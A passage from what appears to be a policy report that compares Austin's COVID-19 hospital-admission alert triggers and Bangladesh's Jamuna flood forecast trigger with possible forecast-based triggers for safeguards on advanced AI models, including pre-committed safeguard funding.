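Austin, Texas, used something between a forecast trigger and an observed one. From May 2020, the city had a five-stage alert system, with different rules on social distancing and businesses at each stage. It changed stage based on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) simulated the epidemic many times to find the admission thresholds that would keep closures as short as possible while protecting hospitals. UT Austin's *System Linked to Operational Hospitals, Shorter Lockdowns, Lives Saved* says that these thresholds gave a 95% guarantee that hospitals would not be overrun.

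Officials only had to read one number each day, because forecasts had already been used to set the level at which they would act. This resembles setting a wide safety margin below a capability threshold. The city could redo the forecasts when the virus or people's behaviour changed.

A few weeks' difference in timing could matter a great deal. *Healthcare Projections Following a Return to COVID-19 Alert Stage 2* (2021) estimated the chance that Austin would run out of intensive-care capacity if it relaxed from stage 3 to stage 2 on each of four dates in April 2021. The chance was 48% for the earliest date, 7 April, and 31%, 6% and 3% for the three later dates.

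The university credits the system with keeping hospitals working and shortening lockdowns, but its designers are judging their own work, and nobody can observe how Austin would have fared without it. The system also needed daily data from three competing hospital groups, and most American cities didn't have comparable data in the early months of the pandemic.

Acting on forecast cases would have given more warning, but small errors in an epidemic's growth rate quickly become large errors in the forecast. If cases double every seven days, they rise 16-fold in four weeks, and if they double every ten days, they rise sevenfold. Early in a wave, forecasters often can't tell these apart. Reported cases also depend on how many people get tested. American case forecasts did worst when cases were changing fastest, which is when a trigger would have depended on them most. *Projections for Austin's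 COVID-19 staged alert system* later considered reported cases as an extra indicator, but used the current count rather than a forecast.

AI forecasts have the same problem, though it develops more slowly, as METR's two estimates of the doubling time showed. Austin's solution was to use an indicator that was close enough to the harm to be reliable and early enough to leave some time to respond. The share of attack steps that a model completes might be such an indicator for hacking, if the experiment proposed earlier supports this, but nobody has an equivalent for biological weapons.

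### How AI compares

The Bangladesh trigger is the clearest success among these cases, and several things helped it that AI developers mostly lack.

The Jamuna flood trigger could be tested against eight past events in 33 years, a small sample that was enough only because a false readiness alarm cost so little. AI developers have hardly any confirmed crossings of a dangerous threshold to test against. Even a long record can go out of date. The trigger was meant for rare floods, but the Jamuna passed the activation level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, after passing it only four times in the previous quarter-century or so. Hassan suggests that the cause may be climate change or changes in the river itself.

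The European and Bangladeshi forecasters had no stake in the $5.34 million, and the agencies that received it would, if anything, have wanted the trigger to fire. An AI developer, like the German banks, has a stake in its own forecast. Anyone can also check the flood forecast against the public water level at Bahadurabad, whereas a company's pilot runs are private.

The money was ready, which is the easiest condition to meet in AI, though no company's published framework meets it. Before a training run, the January developer could put $200 million into an account for safeguards and have an assessor approve a plan for spending it. If the forecast passed the cutoff, work would start that day without a budget meeting. If the forecast stayed below the cutoff until tests found no dangerous capability, the company would get its money back. It would still have a reason to understate the forecast,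 but managers could no longer delay the work by arguing over its cost after the forecast arrived.

A false flood alarm does limited damage, because families who get $53 and no flood are better off and the fund loses a few million dollars at most. A false alarm that leads a company to add misuse filters or harder tests is fairly similar, because the company can use them for later models. A pause is much more like an evacuation, which a government can't order often. In 1995, the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people from land behind dykes that then held.

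Finally, the actions could be finished in the time the forecast gave. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues begin by ruling out any that can't, so a five-day warning can trigger handouts of cash and animal feed but not the building of drainage canals. By that test, forecasts of the next model's capabilities suit misuse filters, which take months to put in place. Security against the most capable states may take five years, and no forecast of a specific dangerous ability has been reliable that far ahead. Bangladesh builds its slowest protection without waiting for a flood forecast. Since the 1960s, the government has built about 800 kilometres of embankments along the Jamuna floodplain.
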